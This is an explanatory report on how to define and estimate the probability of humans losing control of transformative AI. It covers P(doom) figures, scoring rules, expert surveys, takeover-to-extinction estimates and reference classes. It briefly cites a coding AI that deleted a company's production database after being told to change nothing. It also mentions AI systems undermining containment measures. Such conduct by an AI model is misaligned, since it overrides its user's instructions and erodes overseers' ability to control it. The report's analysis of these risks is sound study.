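# Estimating the Probability That Transformative AI Stays Under Human Control

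## What these probabilities are and why people state them

People who work on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often estimate the probability of a particular outcome, such as AI killing everyone or humans losing control of it. Many of them then use the estimate to argue for a course of action. One of the most widely repeated figures comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. In September 2026 a BBC interviewer asked him whether AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing all humans within a decade. Hinton replied, "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me," but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate" (*Geoffrey Hinton's AI warning*, The News International, 2026).

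Hinton said that nobody knows how to estimate this probability, but he plainly thought his 10% figure meant something, because in the same interview he called a figure of 1% silly, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *"AI教父"辛顿* (2026). In another interview, transcribed in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full "not inconceivable" quote*, he joked that the chance was somewhere between 0 and 100 percent, and would say only that AI wiping out humanity was "not inconceivable". At a conference session that Digital Watch summarised in *Are we creating alien beings?*, he gave a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years and called all such numbers "just gut feelings".

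Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, objected that Hinton's usual range of 10% to 20% was "not grounded on science", according to Constantin (2026), in *'We're creating alien beings'*. Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk rather than predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing.

### Belief as a betting price

Hinton's 10% is a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly a person believes something, whether or not any frequency data support it. An aircraft's accident rate comes from counting. If a type of aircraft has made 20 million flights and crashed on four of them, its rate is 0.2 per million flights, and anyone with the records can check it. Hinton has no such records, because no known civilisation has built machines cleverer than itself. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* likewise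 explains that someone who says 20% does not mean that doom has followed in a fifth of past cases.

The standard way to define "how strongly" precisely is through betting. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If you think 10p is the fair price, so that you would be as willing to sell the ticket as to buy it, your probability for the event is 0.1, or odds of 9 to 1 against.

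Prices of this kind have to be consistent with each other. If someone prices a ticket on "humans lose control of AI by 2050" at 10p and a ticket on "humans do not lose control of AI by 2050" at 80p, a stranger can buy both for 90p and collect £1 whatever happens, so the seller is certain to lose 10p. If the two prices added up to more than £1, the stranger could guarantee a profit by selling the tickets instead. Only prices that sum to exactly £1 prevent both losses. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed this argument in the 1920s and 1930s, and showed that a person who wants to avoid every such sure loss has to follow the ordinary rules of probability.

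Consistency is a weak requirement, though. A person who gives 1% to catastrophe and 99% to its absence meets it, and so does a person who gives 90% and 10%. Checking for consistency can reveal confused beliefs, but it can't show which of two consistent sets of beliefs is closer to the truth.

Bets on human extinction are also hard to settle, because nobody would be left to collect. The usual solution is for the sceptic to pay first, handing over, say, £10 today, and for the worried party to repay a larger sum in ten years if people are still alive. For someone who believes the probability of extinction is 10%, the break-even repayment before interest is £10 divided by 0.9, or about £11.11. But £10 in a savings account at 3% would grow to £13.44 over the same decade, so interest affects the repayment more than the belief the bet is meant to reveal. A betting price is therefore useful for defining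 a 10% belief, but not much use for finding out who holds one.

Hinton's 10% could double after a bad year without anyone having made an arithmetic mistake, whereas no argument will change the 10% chance of rolling a seven on a ten-sided die. The number alone doesn't show this difference, and people inside the field know it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes a 10% figure inside an AI lab as possible shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Huang is right if he means that nobody counted anything to reach 10%, and Hinton would agree. But some of these numbers can still be better than others, because a belief that isn't based on a frequency can rest on better or worse reasons.

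### What the number is a probability of

A probability has to refer to a specific event, but people discussing AI risk often leave the event vague. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which is too vague for anyone to check.

In this report, transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. A controllable outcome is a future in which transformative AI exists and humans can still correct it, stop it and decide what happens next. Loss of control is a future in which AI systems act against human wishes and humans can no longer correct or stop them, though this need not mean extinction. P(doom), read "the probability of doom", is an informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.

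Most of the difficulty is in defining that last term. *Disambiguating Doom* separates the death of billions of people from the death of all of them, and both from an existential disaster, which is the loss of much or all of the value the future could have held. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers anything that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential", which can include events that large numbers of humans survive. News coverage uses the term even more broadly. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Writers also differ over "disempowerment", which can mean anything from a violent takeover to a slow decline into irrelevance.

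Subtracting someone's P(doom) from one does not give the chance that humans stay in control. A hypothetical set of beliefs about the year 2100 shows why.

| State of the world in 2100 | Probability | Controllable outcome? | Doom, if doom means extinction? | Doom, if doom means existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transformative AI | 20% | No | No | No |
| Humans control transformative AI and use it tolerably well | 45% | Yes | No | No |
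| Humans control transformative AI, and a small group uses it to rule for good | 10% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Humans have lost control for good but survive | 15% | No | No | Yes |
| Humans have lost control and died out | 10% | No | Yes | Yes |

The person who holds these beliefs gives 55% to a controllable outcome. If doom means extinction, their P(doom) is 10% and the subtraction yields 90%, which is far too high: it sweeps in the worlds where AI never became powerful and the worlds where people live on under machines they can't correct. If doom means existential catastrophe, P(doom) is 35% and the subtraction yields 65%. That looks closer to 55%, but only because two errors partly cancel. The 65% still includes the worlds without transformative AI, and it leaves out the ones where humans kept control and did something terrible with it. (Whether rule by a small group deserves to count as "human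 control" at all is a fair question, and the answer moves the total by ten points.)

One person's estimates can differ widely depending on the outcome being estimated. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who had led work at OpenAI on making AI systems do what people intend, put about 50% on humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put only about 20% on extinction and about 20% on an AI takeover, with some overlap between the two. His P(doom) could therefore be given as 20% or 50%, depending on which outcome counts as doom.

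### Conditions and deadlines

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing assuming another is true. It equals the probability that both are true divided by the probability of the one assumed. In the table, the probability of loss of control is 25% and that of transformative AI is 80%, so the probability of loss of control given transformative AI is 25 divided by 80, or about 31%. The probability of a controllable outcome given transformative AI is 55 divided by 80, or about 69%.

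A second person might agree that transformative AI would carry a 31% risk of losing control but think there is only a 40% chance that anyone will build it by 2100. Their overall figure would be about 12.5%, half that of the first person. The two could argue about how dangerous AI is without noticing that they agree on that and disagree about how fast the technology will advance.

Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) argues that this kind of confusion makes the term harmful. King lists several things people might mean by it: that AI kills us within five to ten years, that it kills us within 80 to 200 years, that we die shortly after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental work), or that we die shortly after someone builds superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at such work). King says these could have wildly different probabilities,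 and people would disagree about them for different reasons.

The condition is easily lost when a remark is repeated. In September 2026, on joining OpenAI's board, Christiano wrote that "if we build superintelligence without more robust alignment" he expected humanity to lose control of it permanently, and that if this happened, most people could die. (Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend.) The first claim has two conditions, and the second depends on the first coming true. A headline that said "Christiano expects AI to take over" would misreport him by leaving out those conditions.

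### Calibration and scoring

Weather forecasters and bookmakers also state probabilities, and people can grade them. One test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of 50 events, about five should happen if the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. If 15 happen, the forecaster's estimates were too low, since the events happened 30% of the time.

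Good calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A scoring rule, a formula that grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known, rewards both calibration and the ability to tell wet days from dry ones.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 10% forecast scores (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if it does. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and scores closer to zero are better. The same forecast scores ln 0.9 ≈ −0.11 if the event doesn't happen and ln 0.1 ≈ −2.30 if it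 does.

Under both the Brier and logarithmic rules, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes 10% can expect an average Brier score of 0.09 from saying so, against about 0.098 from saying 1% and 0.25 from saying 50%. The rules differ in how they treat rare disasters. If the event occurs, forecasters who said 1% and 0.1% get nearly the same Brier score, 0.980 and 0.998. Their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9, and a forecaster who said the event was impossible gets minus infinity. The choice of rule therefore matters a good deal for risks where people disagree over whether the probability is 1% or 0.1%.

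None of this can be used yet to score Hinton's 10% estimate, because the decade isn't over, and if the event occurred, nobody would be left to score it.

### From a forum comment to the evening news

The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to write "p(doom)", in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI. Tyler, a sceptic, asked why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), and suggested that attention-seeking might be part of the reason, since frightening people is good marketing. The forum's regulars and then AI researchers adopted the term as shorthand, and for more than a decade few other people used it.

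It came into wider use in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another prominent AI researcher, began to warn the public. It spread much further in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post that accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios counted over 110 million views of the post. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. The BBC asked Hinton about this figure.

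### What people want the numbers for

Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asks what these forecasts are meant to achieve. He observes that people make predictions for many reasons, such as to make small talk, get attention, build a reputation, and sometimes make a better decision. In arguments about AI, people use the numbers for roughly three purposes.

One reason to state a probability is to rank AI against other problems. In May 2023, Hinton and hundreds of others signed a statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear ..." (Fortune, 2023). The statement contained no probability. Rough figures can be enough for ranking, because 5% and 15% are both far above one in a million, as long as all the figures refer to the same harm and deadline. Ranking is harder when people disagree about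 the order of magnitude. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, puts P(doom) at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, who helped to found modern machine learning, calls it "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

Choosing a policy takes more than a single P(doom) figure. A ban on superintelligence, which the US senator Bernie Sanders has proposed, is worth considering to the extent that it would lower the chance of catastrophe, and a P(doom) of 10% alone doesn't give the chance with the ban or without it. It also doesn't identify which danger to prepare for. Harford retells a story about a mainframe computer maker whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether that power would sit in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles. Even a perfect forecast could not have stopped them from building the wrong machines. A government with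 an excellent estimate of P(doom) could be in a similar position. If most of the risk comes from people using AI to design biological weapons, the remedies are quite different from those for AI systems that slip out of human control.

People also state these probabilities to persuade. Hinton described this purpose when he said that he was pointing to a serious risk. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues against building superintelligence, uses the figures in the same way on its page *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, which collects statements and P(doom) estimates from well-known scientists. A round number is enough for this purpose, since the speaker needs the audience to take the danger seriously and doesn't need them to tell 10% from 13%. But the audience may mistake it for a number based on measurement. Axios asks its readers to imagine Boeing's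 head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. A figure like that from Boeing would normally be based on test flights and accident records.

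## Defining what counts as staying in control

The wording of a question about AI risk can change a person's answer several-fold, even when their beliefs stay the same. For example, *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* presents Christiano's estimates as diagrams. He gave an 11% chance to an AI takeover that kills most people within ten years of someone building powerful AI, but a 46% chance to humanity irreversibly messing up its future in that time. Anyone estimating the probability that humans stay in control therefore has to decide first which outcomes count as losing control.

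### A ladder of outcomes

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, distinguishes four outcomes, from most to least severe. In extinction, no humans survive. In near-extinction, the human population is drastically smaller for thousands of years. In a loss of autonomy, AI systems dominate so thoroughly that people can no longer make meaningful choices or control their own destiny. In a loss of control, AI systems hold political power over humanity but may leave people much personal freedom.

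The table gives a hypothetical person's beliefs about these outcomes.

| Outcome | Probability of this outcome | Probability of this outcome or a worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 4% | 4% |
| Near-extinction | 2% | 6% |
| Loss of autonomy | 6% | 12% |
| Loss of control only | 12% | 24% |

This person would answer 4% if asked about extinction and 24% if asked about losing control in any of these ways. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, near-extinction and loss of autonomy over a few thousand years as humanity failing to survive, but not mere loss of control. On their definition, the person in the table gives humanity an 88% chance of survival, which includes a 12% chance of living under the political rule of machines. Their "survival stories", which describe how humanity might avoid destruction, therefore don't all involve humans staying in charge.

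They say that their choice of terms makes no real difference to their arguments, and that readers can substitute their own. That's reasonable for an argument about whether the danger is serious, but the choice does affect the probability estimates, as they acknowledge when they note that a stricter notion of doom has a lower probability.

The ladder also ranks outcomes by how bad they are, not by what causes them. A terrorist group could use an obedient AI system to design a pathogen that killed everyone, and no AI system would have escaped human control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people could permanently lose their influence over the future while remaining alive and prosperous. An argument that extinction is very unlikely, for instance because people live in so many different places, does little to show that this kind of disempowerment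 is unlikely.

### Where loss of control begins

The mildest outcome on the ladder is the hardest to define. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, compared two definitions from broad expert consultations. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report* defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control".

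Some past incidents count as loss of control under one of these definitions but not another. Stix and colleagues cite a coding system that wiped a company's production database after its user told it not to change anything. The user couldn't reliably direct the system, so the incident arguably meets the European definition. It doesn't meet the one in the *International AI Safety Report*, because people regained control easily. A forecaster asked for the probability of loss of control by 2030 could reasonably say nearly 100% under the European definition and a few per cent under the report's.

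Stix and colleagues propose three grades: deviations, which are easy to contain; bounded loss of control, which does great damage but can still be contained; and strict loss of control, which is as severe and permanent as human extinction. They place scenarios on this scale by estimating the economic damage. The scale is useful for planning against disasters, but they exclude human disempowerment because they consider it too uncertain, so the scale has no obvious place for a rich and peaceful world that machines govern permanently.

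Humans could lose control of AI without a revolt by machines. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) counts passively ceding control as a loss of control, alongside AI systems actively undermining the measures meant to contain them. In the passive case, people hand over important decisions because they trust the systems or because their competitors have already done so. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews only the evidence on AI systems that seek power, so any probability estimate based on it leaves out most of the risk of passive loss of control.

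Delegating a task to an AI system isn't enough to count as losing control, or every airline passenger would have lost control to the autopilot. Sienicki and Sienicki ask whether people could realistically reverse the delegation, which depends on things like the right to overrule the system, something to replace it with, and institutions able to change the arrangement. A central bank that lets an AI system set interest rates is still in control if its staff can take the job back next month. It may not be if nobody on the staff remembers how to do the work and the banking system would fail during the handover.

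### Fifty-nine answers to one question

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in existential risk and AI safety, asked attendees, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Among the 59 respondents who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%.

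The question doesn't mention AI, and the organisers left the cause open, so quoting the 25% as the chance of an AI catastrophe misstates the result. One respondent, who thought full extinction fairly hard to bring about, attributed most of their probability to the side effects of new technology, such as nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed.

Respondents also disagreed about what "permanent human disempowerment" meant. One wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they exist today were gone. Another took the phrase to mean that humanity had lost control and that few or none of its values survived. This definition excluded a future in which people deliberately hand power to successors who share many of their values. A respondent who put the probability of extinction below 10% saw a significant chance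 of permanent disempowerment but didn't think it would necessarily be bad. Another asked how much control most people have over their time even today.

Suppose two attendees both believe there is a 10% chance of extinction, a 15% chance that hostile AI systems take power permanently, and a 15% chance that people willingly hand power to AI systems that share their values. If the first counts the willing handover as disempowerment and the second doesn't, the first will answer 40% and the second 25%. The published results would show a 15-point disagreement, even though the two differ only in how they define disempowerment. Nobody can tell how much of the real spread arose this way, because the organisers didn't ask for the probability of each outcome separately.

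One commenter on the results also criticised the choice of guests, arguing that the organisers had invited people from a single cluster of like-minded organisations, which accounted for perhaps 30% of the thinking in the field, and had then recommended memos promoting some of the views they later measured. An organiser accepted the point about selection but thought the memos had less influence, since attendees' votes soon decided which ones were prominent and many people had probably answered before reading them. Another commenter observed that people who think powerful AI is far away are less likely to become leaders in AI safety. So the 25% is best read as the view of the people in that room. A more varied guest list might well have lowered the median, but respondents would still have been answering different questions.

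### From takeover to extinction

The comments on the survey include a clear case of one set of beliefs producing two very different numbers. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote that he put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. On what would happen after a takeover, he mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt guesses that if AI takes over, there is about a 25% chance that it causes human extinction. Multiplying the two gives

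0.35 × 0.25 = 0.0875, or about 9%.

Shlegeris puts the probability of AI takeover at 35% and of extinction at 9%. A headline could accurately report either number, as long as it named the outcome.

The two figures cover different time spans, however, so the 9% is easy to misreport. Shlegeris's 35% is the chance of a takeover by about 2036, while Greenblatt counts any extinction that the takeover causes within 300 years. The 9% is therefore the chance that AI takes over by about 2036 and that humans die out as a result by about 2336. If their numbers are right, the chance of extinction by 2036 must be lower. The 9% also excludes extinction caused by a later takeover, such as one in 2045.

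Greenblatt defines takeover as the seizure of effectively all power by AI systems that go badly against their developers' intentions and that no other group of humans controls. A general's coup with obedient AI soldiers wouldn't count. He also expects a takeover to kill about half of the people alive at the time, so a third headline figure could be the expected share of humanity killed by a takeover by 2036, which is about 17.5% (0.35 × 0.5).

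The chance that an AI takeover leads to human extinction depends heavily on whether the AI systems would have any reason to keep humans alive. Greenblatt thinks that systems with no such reason would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of expanding their industry across the Earth. But sparing humans would probably take less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually use, and he puts the chance that they have at least a slight reason to do so at around 85%. A reader who replied to him put that chance at no more than 10% to 15%. Someone who accepted the reader's figure and the rest of Greenblatt's picture would put the chance of extinction given takeover at 85% or more. Combined with Shlegeris's 35% estimate for takeover, that would imply a chance of extinction of about 30%. Turning another person's takeover estimate into an extinction estimate therefore requires knowing what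 that person expects to happen after a takeover.

### The remaining choices

The choice of deadline can affect the estimate even more than the definition of the outcome. If humans had a constant 1% chance of losing control each year, the chance of losing it would be about 10% within ten years and about 52% by 2100. "Humans will still be in control in 2036" is therefore a much weaker claim than "humans will never lose control".

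The Forecasting Research Institute found a large effect of this kind in 2023, when it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them forecasters with strong records on short-range questions. The median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% for the worried group and 0.12% for the sceptics. The institute also asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, including the loss of half the population and very low well-being. The worried group's median then doubled to 40%, while the sceptics' rose 250-fold to 30%. Because the institute changed both the period and the harms, it's impossible to say how much each contributed. The participants also estimated when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, and the median dates were 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics. Some participants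 might not have minded that outcome, but a person can clearly think extinction this century very unlikely without expecting human control to last.

Whether the question is conditional also matters. A questioner online understood Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, to put the chance of misaligned AI killing everyone by 2032 at around one in a million, and asked him why. He might have thought that nobody would build human-level AI by then, that it wouldn't be capable enough to take over, that misalignment would cause only lesser problems, or that a takeover would leave survivors. Each reason could lead to the same unconditional number but would justify quite different policies. To find out which applies, someone would have to ask for the chance of a takeover given human-level AI by 2032, and then for the chance of extinction given a takeover.

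A forecaster also has to know whether to predict how society will respond to the danger or assume a particular response. Christiano's 22% estimate for a takeover accounted for the efforts he expected people to make to prevent it. When a commenter asked about a world without policy to prevent a takeover, he suggested 50%, and he thought 80% to 90% might be right if the lack of effort continued indefinitely. He also said that "no effort" was hard to define, since companies have their own reasons to make their products behave. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said the reason was growing attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public.

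It also matters which humans have to be in control. The *International AI Safety Report*'s phrase "outside of anyone's control" implies that control isn't lost if a dictator, or a thief who has stolen a model, still has it. Many people at the Summit would want that case counted as a disaster, since 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on the danger of humans using AI to seize power. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's results raised gentler cases, asking whether AI would have "displaced" humans if people deferred to AI advisers that truly represented their interests, or if people gradually enhanced themselves until they became artificial minds.

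The word "permanent" is also hard to apply. A commenter on Christiano's numbers imagined a single immortal dictator who uses AI to rule for a thousand years, after which things improve. That future is terrible for a very long time but not irreversibly ruined. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses whether to define such a catastrophe by how the future turns out or by how much its prospects fall at the time. Under the first definition, people could not tell whether the dictator's takeover was an existential catastrophe until they saw whether things improved a thousand years later. The second would let them judge it on the day he took power, but they would need to agree on how good the prospects had been before.

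### A template and a test

A well-formed question settles all of these choices before anyone gives a number. It can follow this pattern: *If [condition], and assuming [response from society], will [these people] lose the ability to [do what] to [which AI systems], for at least [how long], by [date], according to [what evidence]?*

| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Condition | By the end of 2040, AI can do more than 90% of the jobs of 2025 |
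| Society's response | Whatever response the forecaster expects |
| Who must be in control | The government or courts of any of the ten largest economies |
| Ability lost | Shutting the system down |
| Which AI systems | Any that run the country's power grid, payments or armed forces |
| How long | Five years after the order to shut down |
| Deadline | The order comes by the end of 2060 |
| Evidence | Public records of the order and of the system still running |

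One way to test the wording is to ask whether two strangers in 2066, given complete records of the intervening years, would independently agree on whether the event had happened. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide for people who write forecasting questions, advises deciding which event counts and naming the document or announcement that would prove it. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) notes that forecasting research is also effectively limited to events defined well enough for someone to say clearly whether they occurred.

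The strangers would probably split on the Summit's question if AI systems were running the world according to human values. They should agree about most cases when they use the example in the table. The deleted database doesn't count, because no government ordered a shutdown and failed to get one. A dictator whose AI systems obey him doesn't count either. If a supreme court orders a military AI system to shut down in 2050 and it is still running in 2055, that counts, even if people are living comfortably.

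The decision analyst Ronald Howard proposed a similar test, in which a question must be clear enough for a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the future to answer without exercising judgement. A question can pass this test and still not be useful. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of existential catastrophe included a world economy of less than $1 trillion a year for at least a million years, which a clairvoyant could check but two strangers in 2066 could not.

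Precise wording can still miss cases that matter. If AI systems killed everyone in a week, no court would have time to order a shutdown, and the example would resolve to "no". This is easy to fix by also counting human extinction caused by AI systems acting against human orders as a "yes". Passive loss of control is harder to cover. If governments depend so heavily on an AI system that no leader dares to order a shutdown, the records will contain no failed order. Strangers reading the records will agree on "no", even though many people would say that humans had lost control years before. The definition could require regular shutdown drills, and count a drill as a failed order if a government cancels it because it depends too heavily on the system to switch it off.

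## Choosing a starting figure from past cases

Once forecasters have settled on a question, they need a starting estimate. The usual advice is to find out how often the event happened in similar past cases, and then study the case at hand. The similar cases are the reference class, and the share of them in which the event happened is the base rate.

*Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The question was whether North Korea would launch a missile of medium or longer range between 20 June and 30 September 2019. One forecaster wrote that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths to get attention when he feels ignored. Another wrote that the last known launch of this kind was in 2017. Only the second remark helps a forecaster work out a starting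 probability, though the first may be shrewd.

Suppose the second forecaster splits the past into quarters and finds launches in 8 of the last 24, which gives 33%. Counting only the six quarters since the launches stopped gives 0 out of 6. Forecasting zero would be reckless, so a common correction adds half a success and half a failure to the tally, giving 0.5 ÷ 7, or about 7%. The forecaster then adjusts for what is special about the present, such as talks breaking down, and perhaps ends at 12%. Deciding whether to include the years before 2018 moved the forecast by 26 points, compared with 5 points for the later adjustment.

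Using reference classes does seem to go with accuracy. Karvetski and colleagues used software to detect them in 69,263 written forecasts from a four-year tournament, and found that forecasters who used them more often scored better. The correlation was 0.32, the highest of any feature of the writing that they measured, but it leaves about 90% of the variation in scores unexplained. The questions in these tournaments also ran for only a few weeks to about a year.

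### Freitas-Groff's reference classes

In his 2023 essay *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff collected base rates that might bear on AI smarter than humans. The essay won a second prize in an Open Philanthropy contest on AI's future. The table gives his estimates, for the first 50 years after such AI arrives, of the chance that it causes human extinction and the share of the resources now available to humans that it would come to control.

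| Reference class | Extinction: range | Extinction: weighted average | Control of resources: weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | 0 to 67% | 6.7% | 6% |
| Other proposed extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioweapons | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% | – |
| Earlier inventions | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% | 14% |
| AI systems to date | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% | 31% |
| Serious defects in cars, drugs and meat | Near 0 to 59% | 2.3% | – |
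| Governments and corporations | – | – | 20% |

Several of these figures are proxies. The car figure uses recalls in place of extinctions, and the 14% for inventions is the chance that a major invention transforms the world rather than a share of resources. Freitas-Groff gave the most weight to the species class and the next most to the other extinction threats.

Overall, he put the starting probability of extinction by 2070 somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with an average of 0.03% to 4%. For AI control over present human resources, the range was 5% to 60%, with an average of about 16% to 26%. Each average is a range because he calculated it as both an ordinary mean and a geometric mean, which can differ widely when the estimates differ by factors of thousands. For example, the ordinary mean of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, while their geometric mean (the square root of their product)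 is 0.1%.

The 5% to 60% range measures how much of civilisation's future value will depend on what AI systems do, as Freitas-Groff explained in the forum discussion of *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*. It isn't the probability that humans lose control, because humans could still be directing those systems. When a reader asked about lost autonomy, he offered 10%, "in rough, nebulous terms", as a midpoint between his figures for extinction and for AI influence. That rough 10% is the closest the exercise comes to a starting figure for loss of control.

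He also called the work rough and non-academic, said that the weights and definitions were judgement calls, and asked readers not to take the results as the final word. He believed all these probabilities were higher than the figures he had derived.

### How the class decides the answer

About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out after humans reached them. If AI is to humans as humans were to megafauna, the base rate for human extinction is 50%. But humans are one of eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions caused by the other seven. Based on the same extinctions, the average rate is 6.25% across great apes and 0.11% across roughly 450 species of primate.

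The right choice among these depends on what makes humans comparable to advanced AI. Someone who thinks intelligence in general matters should count gorillas and lemurs, which are clever but have not wiped out other species, while someone who thinks the danger begins only at the human level should leave them out. Freitas-Groff saw merit in both positions because humans may be an outlier but are also the most intelligent case.

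One reader suggested the other human species alive when *Homo sapiens* appeared as a closer match. Freitas-Groff had looked into these species and thought that perhaps one of about 18, the Neanderthals, had died out because of *Homo sapiens*, a rate of about 6%. He left these species out because experts still dispute what killed the Neanderthals.

Inventions raise a similar difficulty. No invention has caused human extinction, so the count of "successes" is always zero and the estimate depends entirely on how many inventions are counted. Freitas-Groff used the half-a-success correction. His results imply that he counted 81 individual inventions that might once have looked threatening, which gives 0.5 ÷ 82, or 0.6%. Grouping the same inventions into nine broad categories gives 0.5 ÷ 10, or 5%.

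The adjustments also take judgement. Humans took thousands of years to spread across the world, and AI might move much faster. Freitas-Groff gave half his weight to AI working at the pace of a biological species, with almost none of the change happening in the first 50 years, and half to a pace set by computing power, which would fit all of it into that period. This assumption cuts the average share of resources taken by a new species from 12% in the long run to 6% in the first 50 years.

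Critics call arguing from past cases "reference class tennis", because each side can keep answering the other's class with one of its own. Freitas-Groff replies that the exercise at least shows what a person has to believe to reach a given number. Among his classes, only the megafauna that humans killed off give a probability of extinction around 50% or higher.

### Why ignorance doesn't mean 50/50

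A person who distrusts all of these classes may fall back on one half because nobody knows the answer. A commenter on the LessWrong post *I believe some AI doomers are overconfident* argued that the outcome is unpredictable once transformative AI arrives, and that survival and extinction should each get 50% because there is no reason to favour survival over extinction.

Another commenter used the same reasoning to get a very different answer. If we have no idea what will happen, there is no reason to favour any particular number of surviving humans, so every number from zero to the population of an intergalactic civilisation is equally likely. Extinction is only one of these many possibilities, so its probability is almost zero. If each living person instead has a separate 50% chance of survival, about half of humanity would live, and the chance that all eight billion people die is again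 almost zero. The second commenter didn't believe either argument, but couldn't see how they differed in structure from the original. The first commenter conceded that the choice of starting distribution matters.

Both were using the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to each of several possibilities when there is no reason to prefer one. It works for a die because its faces are physically alike, so everyone divides the possibilities into six. There is no comparable basis for dividing up the future of AI. Dividing it into "humans keep control" and "humans don't" gives a 50% probability that humans keep control. Dividing it into the five states of the world in 2100 listed in this report's first table, at 20% each, gives 40%, because humans control transformative AI in two of them. A person who set betting prices using both divisions at once would face a sure loss.

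The results can be further apart than that, even when two starting assumptions seem to express the same ignorance. Someone who knows nothing about the risk of losing control over the next century might treat every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which gives a 50% chance of keeping control. Suppose they instead treat every value of the yearly risk, *p*, as equally likely and assume that it stays constant. The chance of keeping control for 100 years is then (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, and averaging this over all values of *p* from 0 to 1 gives 1/101, or about 1%.

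One advantage of a 50% forecast is that its Brier score can't be worse than 0.25, whatever happens. But the same is true of a 50% forecast that the Moon will break up tomorrow, so this limit doesn't make 50% a reasonable estimate. It's a mistake to choose 50% for loss of control because evidence is lacking, though evidence might still lead someone to that figure.

### The objection that no class fits

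The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think the search for a reference class for AI risk is hopeless. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from other drivers in the same city, and a different choice of data might shift the result by 20%. For AI, people have proposed classes such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are a forecaster's main uncertainties.

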